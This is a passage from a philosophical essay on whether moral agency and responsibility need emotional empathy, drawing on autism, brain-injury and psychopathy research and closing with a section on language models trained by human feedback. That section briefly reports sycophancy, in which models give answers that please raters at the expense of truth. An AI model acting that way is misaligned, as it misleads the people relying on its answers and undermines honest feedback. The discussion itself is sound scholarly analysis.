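In one study that Bollard describes, Marian Sigman and colleagues had parents pretend to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who did notice reacted emotionally and then tried to comfort the parent as often as the other children did. In another study, by Isabel Dziobek and colleagues, autistic adults had trouble inferring people's states of mind from photographs. When the experimenters told them the answers, their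 emotional responses were about as strong as other people's. Grandin, who hadn't noticed that Sacks was thirsty, was deeply affected when he told her about a young man whose violent tics had led him to blind himself. Sinclair describes the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring".

Some autistic people report blunted feeling, but researchers increasingly attribute this to alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. A 2019 pooled analysis by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues found alexithymia in about 50% of autistic people and 5% of non-autistic people. Patil and colleagues report that once researchers take alexithymia into account, autism itself no longer predicts unusual brain responses to other people's pain. Earlier researchers may therefore have mistaken an effect of alexithymia for an effect of autism.

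This could confuse research on moral judgement, including studies that use dilemmas like the footbridge case. *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults* (2013) reported that autistic adults were more willing than others to kill one person with their own hands to save several, but the study used only one dilemma of each kind. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* suggested that alexithymia might explain the result, because people with more alexithymic traits feel less concern for the person they would have to kill.

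Patil and colleagues tested this with 17 autistic adults and a comparison group of 17 others. Fifteen of the autistic adults and 16 of the comparison group completed the dilemmas. Seven of those 15 autistic participants had clinical levels of alexithymia, and none of the comparison group did. Each participant answered six dilemmas about harming someone up close, six about harming someone at a distance, and six practical questions with no moral content. The two groups made similar choices. The autistic participants were slightly less willing to harm someone up close, but that difference could have been due to chance.

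The autistic participants also reported more emotional arousal than the comparison group, rating the up-close dilemmas about 4.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 20. They rated the practical questions 3.7 points higher too, so they seem to have found the whole task more arousing, not only the moral part. Participants with more autistic traits were less willing to sacrifice someone, apparently because demanding social situations distressed them more. Those with more alexithymic traits were more willing, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim. These two effects could have cancelled out in the group average. But 15 people are too few to reliably estimate so many relationships at once, and the link between alexithymia and concern for the victim was only marginally significant.

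Someone with alexithymia may feel a great deal but be unable to tell whether he is anxious or angry, whereas the nurse has no sympathy to identify. Even strong evidence about alexithymia would therefore need to be applied carefully to the nurse's case.

*The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments* (Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) reports the result most helpful to Kennett. The study matched autistic and non-autistic participants for alexithymia and asked them how morally acceptable it was to say things that would provoke various emotions. According to Patil and colleagues, alexithymia predicted the judgements of the non-autistic participants but not those of the autistic ones. This suggests that autistic people may rely less on their own emotions when they judge, and more on what they have worked out. But this is one study of hypothetical cases, and failing to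 find a relationship is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Kennett's comparison therefore doesn't show that morality is possible without affective empathy, because many of the people she had in mind have it. Felletti likewise concludes that studies of autism can't show how much affective empathy matters to moral reasoning. But Grandin and Sinclair show that people can learn to recognise others' distress by deliberate inference when they don't notice it intuitively, and the nurse needs that ability too.

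### Who fails to understand whom?

Autistic scholars have objected to how this debate treats autistic people. Deborah Barnbaum argued in *The Ethics of Autism* that autistic people lack what they would need to be full members of the moral community. Robert Chapman, an autistic philosopher, replies in *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?*, a post on the Critical Neurodiversity website, that the argument counts only autistic people's misunderstandings of others. Chapman draws on the autistic sociologist Damian Milton, who described a "double empathy problem" in which autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other. If moral agency requires understanding other people, Chapman says, non-autistic people are also limited when they deal with autistic people. Their limitation may even be worse, because a society that mostly ignores autistic people's needs gives others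 little practice in noticing them.

The evidence for the double empathy problem is mixed. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of only autistic people kept as many details as chains of only non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In 2025 Crompton's team published a larger study, of 311 people, in which mixed chains did no worse than the others. Neither study found that autistic people were worse at passing on the story.

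Chapman's point has support beyond those experiments. The doctors who operated on newborns with little pain relief had ordinary feelings but still didn't recognize that the babies were in pain. Sympathy works best with people whose distress looks familiar. With an unusual patient, an unsympathetic nurse who knows she misses things, and asks, might do better than a sympathetic colleague who trusts her first impression.

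### Brain injury in adulthood

Injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain, is more directly relevant to feeling. According to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, adults with this injury usually have normal intelligence, memory and language. But they tend to become self-centred, lack empathy and make bad decisions, and their emotions are blunted apart from outbursts of frustration.

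One well-known patient, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot, was a successful family man until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was in his thirties. Afterwards he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him tests of social and moral reasoning, and he did at least as well as healthy people. He could list many ways of handling a difficult situation and predict their consequences, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

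Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients like Elliot still make genuine moral judgements. They learned what "wrong" means when they were healthy, they still use the word the same way, and they reach ordinary conclusions with it. But emotionally charged pictures that make other people sweat produce little response in them, and they often fail to act on what they know. Roskies took this as evidence against internalism, because it suggests that moral judgement can survive without the motivation that usually comes with it. For the nurse, the more important implication is that someone might still grasp moral considerations after losing the bodily reactions that once came with them.

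Kennett and Fine (2008), in *Internalism and the evidence from psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, replied that these patients are not good counterexamples to internalism. Judging what someone in a story should do is different from judging, in a real situation, that one must act oneself. Elliot's remark suggests that he could make the first kind of judgment but not the second. The nurse could also be moved to stop without any change in her skin, so a lack of sweating doesn't show a lack of motivation.

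Michael Koenigs and colleagues published the most influential study of these patients' judgements in 2007. They gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, 12 patients with damage elsewhere and 12 people with no brain damage. In one scenario, a crying baby will give away a group hiding from soldiers, and the only way to save everyone else is to smother the baby. *How does morality work in the brain?* reports that the ventromedial patients were much more likely than the other groups to approve of sacrificing someone in hard dilemmas like this one. They answered like the other groups when the harm was less direct, and all three groups rejected harming someone for selfish reasons.

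So these patients still knew that it is wrong to hurt people for one's own benefit, but they seemed to have lost an extra reluctance to harm someone directly when it would save more lives. On Greene's view of the footbridge case, a person could lose this reluctance without failing to recognize a moral reason, though anyone who objects to using a person as a means would disagree.

Other experiments link the reluctance to sacrifice someone to bodily arousal. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a study in which healthy people whose skin responded more strongly to a dilemma were less likely to endorse the harm. Ventromedial patients showed no such response before endorsing the harm. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied people with damage to the hippocampus,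 which is important for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients were more aroused than healthy people and approved of fewer sacrifices, so not all brain damage makes people more willing to sacrifice someone.

The claim that late injury leaves moral knowledge intact needs two qualifications. First, Liane Young and colleagues found in 2010 that ventromedial patients were unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, so their moral judgement had changed even when they were assessing other people. Second, these patients still have feelings. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that they rejected unfair offers in a bargaining game more often than others did, though this left them with nothing. Their refusals look like anger they couldn't control. Elliot and the nurse may both lack sympathy, but Elliot has also lost some control over the feelings he still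 has.

### Brain injury in childhood

Elliot had more than thirty years to learn about right and wrong before his injury. To find out whether he needed feeling to learn it, researchers have looked for the few people who had similar injuries as small children. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* credits Ackerly and Benton with reporting the first such patient in 1948.

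In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two more patients. A vehicle ran over the first when she was 15 months old, and she seemed to recover within days. By the age of three, she hardly responded when her parents scolded or physically punished her. As a teenager she stole, lied and attacked people, and she later neglected her baby. The second patient had a brain tumour removed when he was three months old. He was less disruptive as a child, but as an adult he ran up debts, stole, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them. Neither showed guilt. Both had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings were well adjusted.

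Both had normal intelligence, but unlike Elliot, they reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly by thinking about how to avoid punishment, which the researchers considered typical of ten-year-olds. They also thought of few ways to settle conflicts between people. The Iowa team had studied more than 25 patients injured as adults, and most of them did not steal or attack people. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the two had never acquired the social knowledge that people injured as adults keep.

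In *Arrested development* (2014), Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues compared a small group of patients with early injuries to patients with adult injuries. The early group was more likely than healthy people to endorse breaking moral rules or physically hurting someone for their own benefit. The adult group rejected such acts, as healthy people did. Participants with psychopathy answered more like the early group, but typical psychopaths don't have this kind of brain damage, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*. Anderson's patients also differed from most descriptions of psychopathy in that their aggression was impulsive and their attempts to cover up what they had done were almost childlike.

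Age at injury seems to matter in other studies too. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two in which earlier injury led to milder intellectual problems but worse social and moral reasoning. Brain injuries in early childhood often do less lasting harm to language than the same injuries would later, because other parts of the brain take over, but moral learning apparently doesn't recover as well.

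### Necessary for learning but not afterwards?

The contrast between Elliot and Anderson's patients suggests that people need feeling to learn to recognise moral considerations but can do without it once they have learned, though the evidence doesn't isolate feeling well enough to support this conclusion. If it were true, the nurse couldn't have learned to recognise moral considerations without ever having felt something for other people. It would also fit Larsen's suggestion that people need emotion mainly in childhood.

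The early injuries impaired several kinds of learning. Both of Anderson's patients did badly at a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and one had trouble using "right" or "wrong" feedback to work out how to sort cards. In a gambling game, both kept choosing cards that paid well at first but lost money overall. None of these tasks involves anyone else's distress. In terms of the learning rule, the patients may have registered the outcome r normally but barely updated the stored value V. Someone with that problem would have trouble learning about morality however much they felt.

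The two patients also had some feeling. A sudden loud noise made their skin respond normally, and the second patient had outbursts of anger. But they didn't show the small anticipatory skin response that healthy people develop before a risky choice in the gambling game. Adults with ventromedial injuries also lack this response, which may help people learn from what happened last time. However, a change in sweating isn't a conscious feeling, and an unfelt signal might help people learn in the same way.

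With so few patients, unusual cases can also be misleading. In 1990 another team described two adults with early frontal damage and immature moral reasoning, but both had come to psychiatrists because their behaviour was so disturbed. People with similar injuries who grew up to be reasonably decent would have been less likely to be studied. An early injury can also change a child's life in ways that affect her moral learning. The girl who had been run over entered the first of several treatment facilities at 14 and had no friends, so she was missing much of the ordinary experience that other teenagers learn from.

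B.W., the boy born with a malformed frontal region, does not fit the simplest version of the theory, because he could give a moral reason for not punching people. Even if he had only learned what to say, his case suggests that early abnormalities do not always have the same outcome.

The nurse also learned from correction, which is her most important difference here from Anderson's patients. The girl in Iowa hardly reacted to punishment at three, and structured programmes of rewards and penalties did not help her as a teenager. To find out whether someone like the nurse could exist, we would need to follow a child who felt little for other people but could still learn from her mistakes, and whose teachers kept explaining whom she had hurt and how. Anderson and colleagues thought that even patients like theirs might learn through other parts of the brain if teachers changed the balance between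 reward and punishment, but they had not yet tried this.

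## Can an agent without moral feeling be answerable to others?

Five minutes before her shift ends, the nurse on the burns ward sees a patient's hand tighten on the bed rail. She infers that she is hurting him but finishes the dressing anyway. A week later, when he is well enough to speak, he is furious with her. She understands everything he says but feels no guilt. He may be right to blame her, or blaming her may be the same mistake as shouting at a vending machine.

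The act is attributable to the nurse, since it expressed how little weight she gave the man's pain compared with getting home. It is harder to say whether she is accountable for it, and therefore a fit target for his resentment. McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, notes that many philosophers follow Gary Watson in separating the two, because a person's bad behaviour may reflect her bad character even if she lacked the capacity to do better. Some philosophers add a third notion, answerability. People are answerable for an act if it reflects their judgement about reasons, so that it makes sense to ask them to justify it. The man can ask the nurse why she carried on, and she can tell him, but the dispute is about whether he can fairly demand anything more.

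### How much responsiveness is enough?

Most theories of accountability require an agent to have some ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. But we usually blame people for failing to do so. The standard therefore has to be high enough to excuse toddlers without excusing nearly everyone who does wrong.

McGeer and Philip Pettit describe a further difficulty, "the hard problem of responsibility". Suppose the nurse would have stopped on most evenings like this one. On the usual account, that is what it means to be able to respond to the man's pain. But then something, such as tiredness, must explain why she didn't respond this time. If it was beyond her control, she seems to deserve sympathy more than blame.

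Manuel Vargas justifies praise and blame as a system that makes people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them, as Holroyd (2018) explains in *Two ways of socializing moral responsibility*. He thinks the right standard for responsible agency in a given setting is whichever would best serve that aim, so a person can be a responsible agent in one setting and not in another. For example, people who worry about confirming a stereotype about their own group sometimes perform worse, and Vargas thinks such pressures can also make them less sensitive to reasons. On his view, the nurse might be responsible on a quiet morning but not at the end of a double shift on an understaffed ward. Whether she was responsible then would depend partly on whether blaming nurses in that state tends to make them more attentive.

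### Blame as a way of addressing someone

McGeer begins from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson argued that philosophers should study responsibility through the "reactive attitudes", the emotions with which people respond to each other's conduct, such as resentment, gratitude, guilt and forgiveness. One way to develop his idea is to say that a community's norms for these attitudes settle who is responsible, much as the norms of fashion settle what is fashionable. But then a community whose norms treated rats as responsible would make them responsible. A sixteenth-century French court did try rats for eating grain, and even their lawyer never objected that rats were the wrong sort of defendant.

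McGeer thinks an agent must be skilled at recognising moral reasons for blame to be appropriate. Skills develop through feedback, and she argues that this skill needs feedback from other people, because people work out together how they ought to treat one another. Blame is part of this feedback. When we blame someone, we treat her as already able to see what she did wrong, and this helps her become able to see it. Parents do something similar when they talk to babies as if the babies understood.

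McGeer and Pettit compare the capacity to respond to reasons to an immune system, which can fight familiar diseases and become sensitive to new ones. A person likewise responds to some reasons already and can learn to respond to others, often because people whose opinion matters to her point them out. On McGeer's "scaffolding view", responsible agents need only be susceptible to the influence of reactive attitudes, "experienced as a form of moral address".

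Those last words distinguish her view from an older one, associated with J. J. C. Smart, that people are responsible if praise and blame can influence what they do. A dog that stops stealing food after a few scoldings seems to meet Smart's condition. Holroyd objects that his view is coldly manipulative and bypasses the abilities that moral conversation ought to engage. A sanction can change the behavior of a dog, or of a boy with only a stored value for hitting, even if neither understands what was wrong.

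When the man tells the nurse that she knew she was hurting him and should have stopped, he makes a claim that she can accept or dispute. McGeer says that blame calls for a reply. The nurse might explain that the wound couldn't wait, in which case he may have been wrong to blame her. If she has no such excuse, he is asking her to admit she was wrong and commit to doing better. She might also get angry in return, and they would have to argue about what nurses owe their patients. Either of them could learn something from that argument, whereas a trainer who shocks a rat doesn't expect the rat to dispute whether the shock was fair.

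McGeer uses the same idea to answer the hard problem. When the man tells the nurse "you could have done otherwise", McGeer takes him to be urging her to do better and telling her that she can, rather than making a claim about her exact state that evening. McGeer adds that people deserve this sort of feedback, because withholding it would fail to respect them as persons. That may be true, but the nurse could deserve to hear what she did wrong without deserving the man's anger. He may also think she deserves to feel bad about that evening, whether or not it improves her, and McGeer does not try to defend that kind of desert.

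### Doing right for the audience

Gogoshin (2023), in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*, asks whether people who are susceptible to blame in McGeer's sense will end up doing the right things for the wrong reasons. Gogoshin grants that McGeer has a sophisticated answer that accounts for how much people depend on each other for moral knowledge and how easily moral motivation fails. But Gogoshin thinks McGeer has redefined sensitivity to moral reasons to fit the practice of blaming and left out the genuine kind. Gogoshin would rather accept that someone can be a responsible agent by the standards of that practice without being genuinely sensitive to moral reasons. A dissertation on the same theme, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy*, argues that praise and blame directly target people's "social-prudential sensitivities".

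After the man's complaint, the prudent nurse might never hurry a dressing again, because she dislikes having people angry with her. McGeer could say that she hears only a threat and so doesn't experience the blame as moral address. But it is hard for an observer to tell whether someone hears a threat or a reason, and most people probably hear both. A nurse who didn't mind being disliked would in one respect be less open to Gogoshin's worry than her colleagues, because if she changed how she worked after the complaint, she probably wouldn't be doing it to win back the man's approval.

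The scaffolding view also depends on who does the blaming. Holroyd defends a version of it, but points out that McGeer and Pettit are optimistic about the audience, since some people live among others who never criticise them for the right things. Holroyd asks whether a person's audience includes only the people she can realistically expect to face, or also people she could imagine facing, such as members of a group with a moral insight her own circle lacks.

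The two readings disagree about the doctors who operated on newborns with little pain relief. On the narrower reading, the doctors had little capacity to become sensitive to those babies' pain, because few of their colleagues would have blamed them. On the wider reading, they always had that capacity, because they could follow the argument once somebody made it. The wider reading seems right about the doctors, but it could make nearly everybody responsible for nearly everything they overlook, since almost anyone might be persuaded by some imaginable critic.

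An actual audience can also make people worse. Jefferson, Heinrichs and Sifferd (2024) argue in *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* that street gangs make their members less responsive to reasons, and do so more than online communities of incels (men who blame women for their lack of a partner), because gang members are more immersed in the group. A nurse who relies on others to tell her what she has missed would be especially vulnerable among callous colleagues, because she has no reaction of her own to set against what they tell her.

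Holroyd suggests judging accounts like these partly by asking what we want a concept of responsibility for, without assuming that the answer will match our present concept. Holroyd also thinks that holding people responsible includes more responses than praise and blame. This is useful in the nurse's case, because sending her back to ask the patient was a way of holding her responsible that didn't rely on making her feel bad.

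### Does blame have to hurt?

Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, imagines blaming a woman who replies much as the nurse might. She agrees that you have good reason to be angry and that she should have acted differently, and she promises to do better, but she feels nothing. Bernáth thinks you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since you could have just told her why her act was unacceptable. He adds that if she had done something evil, you would still want her to feel worse. He takes these reactions as evidence that the aim of blame is to change people by making them feel guilt or shame.

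His first reaction could equally support McGeer. If telling the woman what was wrong is enough to change what she does, addressing her has worked without hurting her. Some people would call this blame and others criticism, but either way she has been answerable to the person she wronged.

McGeer gives feeling a larger role than this. In her account of ideal blame, the wrongdoer feels sorry, which motivates her to do better, and she shows this through guilt or remorse. The blamer then forgives her. The nurse can't complete this exchange. However, McGeer requires only susceptibility to address, and she only speculates that typical human emotional sensitivities will turn out to be very important in explaining it.

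Guilt does at least two things in the exchange she describes: it moves the wrongdoer to change, and it shows the victim that the wrongdoer has taken his complaint seriously. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right about desire, a desire the nurse doesn't feel might still move her. Slowing down on evenings when nobody was checking would also give the man good evidence that she had listened. People who look stricken when they apologise don't always give such evidence. But he might also want her to be sorry for his sake, and she couldn't offer him that.

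McGeer thinks blame can be appropriate even if it never changes the person blamed, as long as that person has the psychological makeup to become sensitive to moral demands. She would exempt people only on good evidence of a psychological disorder, and ultimately a neurological one. The girl in Iowa with the early brain injury might be exempt. Most people with psychopathic traits have no such injury, and Caldwell's results suggest that some of them can learn to behave better, so McGeer's test would leave many of them open to blame.

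### Knowing that an act is wrong and appreciating it

David Shoemaker thinks that a lack of feeling can keep someone from being answerable to other people's demands. As Finlay (2011) summarises his argument in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, psychopaths have an emotional deficit that makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and people who are insensitive to moral reasons aren't morally responsible. Shoemaker limits this claim to certain kinds of reason and responsibility. He is especially interested in what Stephen Darwall calls second-personal reasons, which come from someone's standing to make a demand. If a patient says "stop", his pain gives the nurse one reason to stop, and his authority over his own body gives her another, which is second-personal. Shoemaker accepts that psychopaths can work out what other people feel, but thinks they don't identify with those feelings, and that this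 is enough to explain why they don't see such demands as reasons.

Sinnott-Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion through criminal law. The test under England's M'Naghten rules of 1843 is whether a defendant knew that his act was wrong. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, it is whether he had substantial capacity to appreciate its wrongfulness, and many jurisdictions use similar words. Sinnott-Armstrong says that statutes and cases leave "appreciate" vague. He proposes that someone appreciates a wrong only if he has an implicit moral attitude to it, of the kind he measured in the priming studies. Because men with high psychopathy scores seemed to lack these attitudes, he concludes that they are not accountable for clear wrongs such as murder.

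He would have courts find them not guilty by reason of insanity and send them to secure units for treatment like that at Mendota. This might also make prisons safer and allow shorter sentences for other offenders. But an offender held until doctors think him safe could be confined much longer than he would have been in prison, so it is not obvious that he would be better off.

The proposal faces a legal obstacle too. Under the Model Penal Code, an abnormality doesn't count as a mental disease if it appears only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. A defendant with psychopathic traits would need evidence of something beyond that conduct, and Sinnott-Armstrong hopes that implicit attitudes could supply it. But someone who spends a week planning to burn down a rival's shop has time to consider who might be inside. If he can work out what is wrong with killing them, it isn't clear why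 lacking an immediate reaction to that thought should legally excuse him.

### Finlay's dilemma

Finlay thinks Shoemaker's argument conflates being unaware of a reason with being unmoved by it. If Shoemaker means that psychopaths are unaware of moral reasons, that would plausibly excuse them, but a lack of feeling wouldn't explain it, because someone who understands other people's emotions well should be able to see which reasons those emotions create. If he means that psychopaths see the reasons but aren't moved by them, a lack of feeling easily explains that. But Finlay doubts that being unmoved excuses anyone, since people could then escape blame just by not caring about what they know.

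Finlay puts more weight on another objection, that the second reading doesn't fit the evidence. He takes Blair's 1995 results as a sign that psychopathic patients had missed something about why harmful acts are wrong. The larger study by Aharoni and colleagues has since weakened this part of his case. If psychopathic people mostly see the reasons but are unmoved by them, the second reading describes them well, and Shoemaker needs to show that being unmoved is an excuse.

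Shoemaker could reply that a person who gives a reason no weight hasn't recognised it. Finlay answers that psychopaths' stated judgements are close to other people's but have little to do with how they behave, so psychopaths are probably reporting what others think. Shoemaker could instead say that psychopaths know about emotions only as people born blind know about colours. Finlay reports that Shoemaker favoured this reply in correspondence, but objects that this would be a gap in understanding and not only in feeling. He also thinks an intelligent and observant psychopath could become an expert on other people's emotions by indirect means. The nurse did roughly that, so even if Finlay is right that many psychopaths have such a gap, it need not be permanent.

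Finlay then sketches a position he says nobody had yet defended, on which psychopaths might be morally but not criminally responsible. He suggests that caring about other people and caring about one's own future both depend on vividly imagining feelings one doesn't have now. Someone who is bad at this will be imprudent as well as callous, so the threat of prison may not restrain him, and it would be unjust to punish him for what he could never have avoided. But we could still judge him morally, provided he acted intentionally, knew the facts that made his act wrong and had no false belief that excused it. Finlay admits that courts punish particular crimes, and that someone who was bound to commit some crime or other might still have been able to avoid the one he committed.

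### Litton and Talbert

Litton (2008) argues in *Responsibility status of the psychopath* that anyone who can govern himself rationally can also understand moral considerations and act on them. He therefore questions whether there are people who reason well about everything except morality. Some philosophers would hold such people responsible because they can govern themselves rationally, while others would excuse them because they can't grasp moral reasons. If Litton is right, we should expect anyone who can't grasp moral reasons to have wider problems with reasoning, and he thinks research on psychopathy has found such problems.

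Newman's experiments fit this prediction, but that may be partly because Hare's checklist gives points for impulsiveness. If some people feel very little for others but manage their own affairs well, Litton would expect them to understand moral reasons and so have a poor excuse for ignoring them.

In "Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest" (2012), Matthew Talbert argues that wrongdoers who can't grasp moral reasons may still guide their behaviour by their own judgements about reasons, and that this can be enough to make them blameworthy. A hospital visitor might steal a patient's morphine, knowing that she will be in agony without it but unable to see why that should stop him. Unlike an object that injures her, he has judged that her agony doesn't count. Talbert thinks she can blame him to protest at how he treated her, even if she has no hope of making him understand.

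One objection is that disregarding someone requires being able to regard her properly, so a man who could never have taken her agony seriously hasn't insulted her. That seems right if he didn't know what agony was, but it is less convincing about the thief, who knew that the patient would be begging for relief and took the morphine anyway. Talbert's argument does, however, support the patient's protest better than it supports other parts of accountability. If the thief really couldn't have seen her pain as a reason, it would be odd for her to expect him to have done better, and punishing him would need some further justification.

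### What the man can expect of the nurse

If Shoemaker is right, the nurse may not be accountable to the man for ignoring his pain, because she doesn't identify with what he feels. Sinnott-Armstrong would presumably excuse her too. But their arguments fit her case less well than they fit psychopathy. She knew that she was hurting him, and she has treated other patients' pain as a reason to stop, so nobody can plausibly deny that she registers such reasons.

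Finlay would find her blameworthy, because she knew the facts and had no false belief that excused her. His argument against punishing psychopaths doesn't apply to her, because she also looks after her own future. Litton would expect someone who reasons as well as she does to be able to grasp moral reasons, and Talbert would say that the man can object to her treating him as less important than her journey home. For McGeer, her training is the best evidence that blaming her makes sense, because she has responded to correction before.

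These philosophers would disagree more about the patient whose silence she misread when she was a student. She didn't know that he was in pain, so Finlay would excuse her, and Talbert would struggle to find any disregard to protest. McGeer could still allow a supervisor to rebuke her for not asking, because the rebuke would help her notice next time. Such a rebuke seems fair as part of her education, but it would be unfair for the patient to resent her as much as the man can resent her now.

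### Agents that experience nothing

The nurse discussed so far can be bored, tired and afraid of losing her job. Bernáth writes about agents with no phenomenal consciousness, and he gives two arguments against holding them morally responsible. The first comes from Robert Sparrow, who argued that it makes sense to hold a machine responsible only if we can imagine punishing or rewarding it. An agent that can't suffer can't be punished, and Bernáth regards blame as a mild punishment or something close to it. The nurse can be punished, but if blame has to work through guilt, as Bernáth thinks, this argument also counts against blaming her.

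Bernáth's second argument is close to Véliz's, and Semler's reply applies to it too. Bernáth thinks a robot carer without consciousness might follow the rules of good care, even in complicated situations, but would not understand why they were good. He adds that people can revise inherited rules in light of their experiences.

Bernáth mainly argues against what he calls the Extension Argument, a common argument for the opposing view. Its defenders claim that, according to science, conscious experience plays no part in causing behaviour, so it can't be what makes people responsible. They also justify blame by its good effects, which machines could produce as well. Bernáth thinks the grounds for these two claims are in tension, and that the second faces a general worry about how anyone could know enough about consequences. He concludes that the argument, as it stands, is too weak to overcome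 the two considerations against it.

The first claim is doubtful in any case. Jaap Hage, whom Bernáth quotes, says there is no evidence that mental events as such influence physical ones. But many philosophers think experiences are physical events in the brain and have effects like any others. Even if experience caused nothing, it could still matter to whether someone deserves blame, as Madva's examples suggest.

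Whether a zombie nurse could meet McGeer's condition depends on how the condition is read. She would understand the man's complaint, admit that he was right and work more slowly from then on. She can't be responsible if experiencing blame as moral address means consciously feeling its force, but she can if it means taking the complaint as a demand that might be justified and answering it. The man would be as safe with her afterwards as with a conscious nurse who had learned the same lesson, though he might stop being angry if he found out that she wasn't conscious and couldn't feel his anger.

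## Do language models trained by feedback respond to moral reasons?

Philosophers can test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whereas they cannot test a zombie nurse. The models learn to make moral judgements from text, and their developers refine those judgements with feedback. Nobody has settled whether the models feel anything, though the preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, which tests them on harmless but taboo acts, assumes that they lack emotional experience. If that assumption is right and some model does respond to moral reasons, Semler is right that an agent can do so without feeling. A model's failure to respond would support Véliz much less, since the model might only have needed better training.

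Developers train a language model in two main stages. They first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make its predictions more accurate. They then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and by asking people to compare pairs of its answers. From these comparisons, they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The second model's score serves as the reward signal r, and developers adjust the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training with these comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

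The reward depends on what raters like, so the raters are in the position of the supervisor who corrected the nurse whenever the relatives looked unhappy. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes a known side effect, sycophancy, in which models produce answers that appeal to the people judging them at the expense of the truth. But before anyone corrects a language model, it has processed countless explanations of why people shouldn't hit each other. That makes it more like someone born blind who has learned about colour from other people than like the boy with one stored number for hitting. It is unclear whether those explanations affect what the model does or only what it can recite.

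### Can moral sensitivity be written down?

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons, argued that machines could not make moral judgements, partly because a computer can only follow a list of rules. No list captures good moral judgement, they said, because following it would be wrong in some cases, much as McDowell said of kindness. They also argued that even a machine that always did the right thing couldn't do it for the right reasons. That argument depends on what a desire is and whether a machine could have one.

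The first premise is plausible, but the second has become less so. Nobody writes a language model's moral rules. The computer running it follows exact rules for multiplying numbers, but none of them are about kindness. Neurons also obey the laws of physics, and we don't conclude from this that a kind person is applying a formula. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that many researchers thought they would have to program a moral theory into a machine or find some equivalent of human moral learning. Training on internet text and human feedback turned out to be enough for at least some moral reasoning. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the best models now appear to have a kind of moral perception that once seemed inconceivable in a machine.

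Joris Graff's 2024 version of the argument also covers learned systems. He describes moral sensitivity as the skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how they matter, and nobody can fully write this skill down. A system that learns from examples may generalise wrongly, because any set of examples fits many patterns. Graff thinks people find the right pattern partly because they share what Wittgenstein called a "form of life". A language model has never been hungry or been hit, but it has learned from text by people who have, and they have written a great deal about how they tell one case from another. Philosophy alone can't settle whether that is enough. Graff's worry suggests looking for mistakes in cases unlike the ones a model has learned from.

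### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, *Nature* published a paper by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues on how to test language models for moral competence. It describes a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the worry as models having the surface form of moral reasoning but no stable commitments. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the *Nature* paper, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and competence means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Kant's tradesman, who deals honestly because it is good for business, shows performance without competence.

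Most published moral test questions, along with commentary on them, appear in language models' training data. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, designed so that a model can't answer them by predicting what the questioner wants to hear. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships. They also want to vary the details of each question. A competent model should judge that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and its verdict should not depend on the day of the week. Researchers should also repeat each question in different words and formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice. Moral norms differ between cultures, so some tests may need to be specific to a culture.

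May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Experimenters could apply his standard without knowing whether a model feels anything. Others use the term more strictly, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. If a model's answers followed the relevant considerations through enough unfamiliar variations, the model would have to be working out which considerations were relevant, and a sceptic who still called its success a facsimile would find it hard to say what was missing.

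### Noticing what matters

Most moral tests give the model a tidy dilemma whose writer has already picked out the morally relevant features. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, add that the tests put too much weight on the accuracy of the verdict and too little on the quality of the reasoning. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to correct both faults. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion and identify any missing information. Members of the public did the same. Other members of the public then compared the answers in pairs, without being told to look for a particular verdict.

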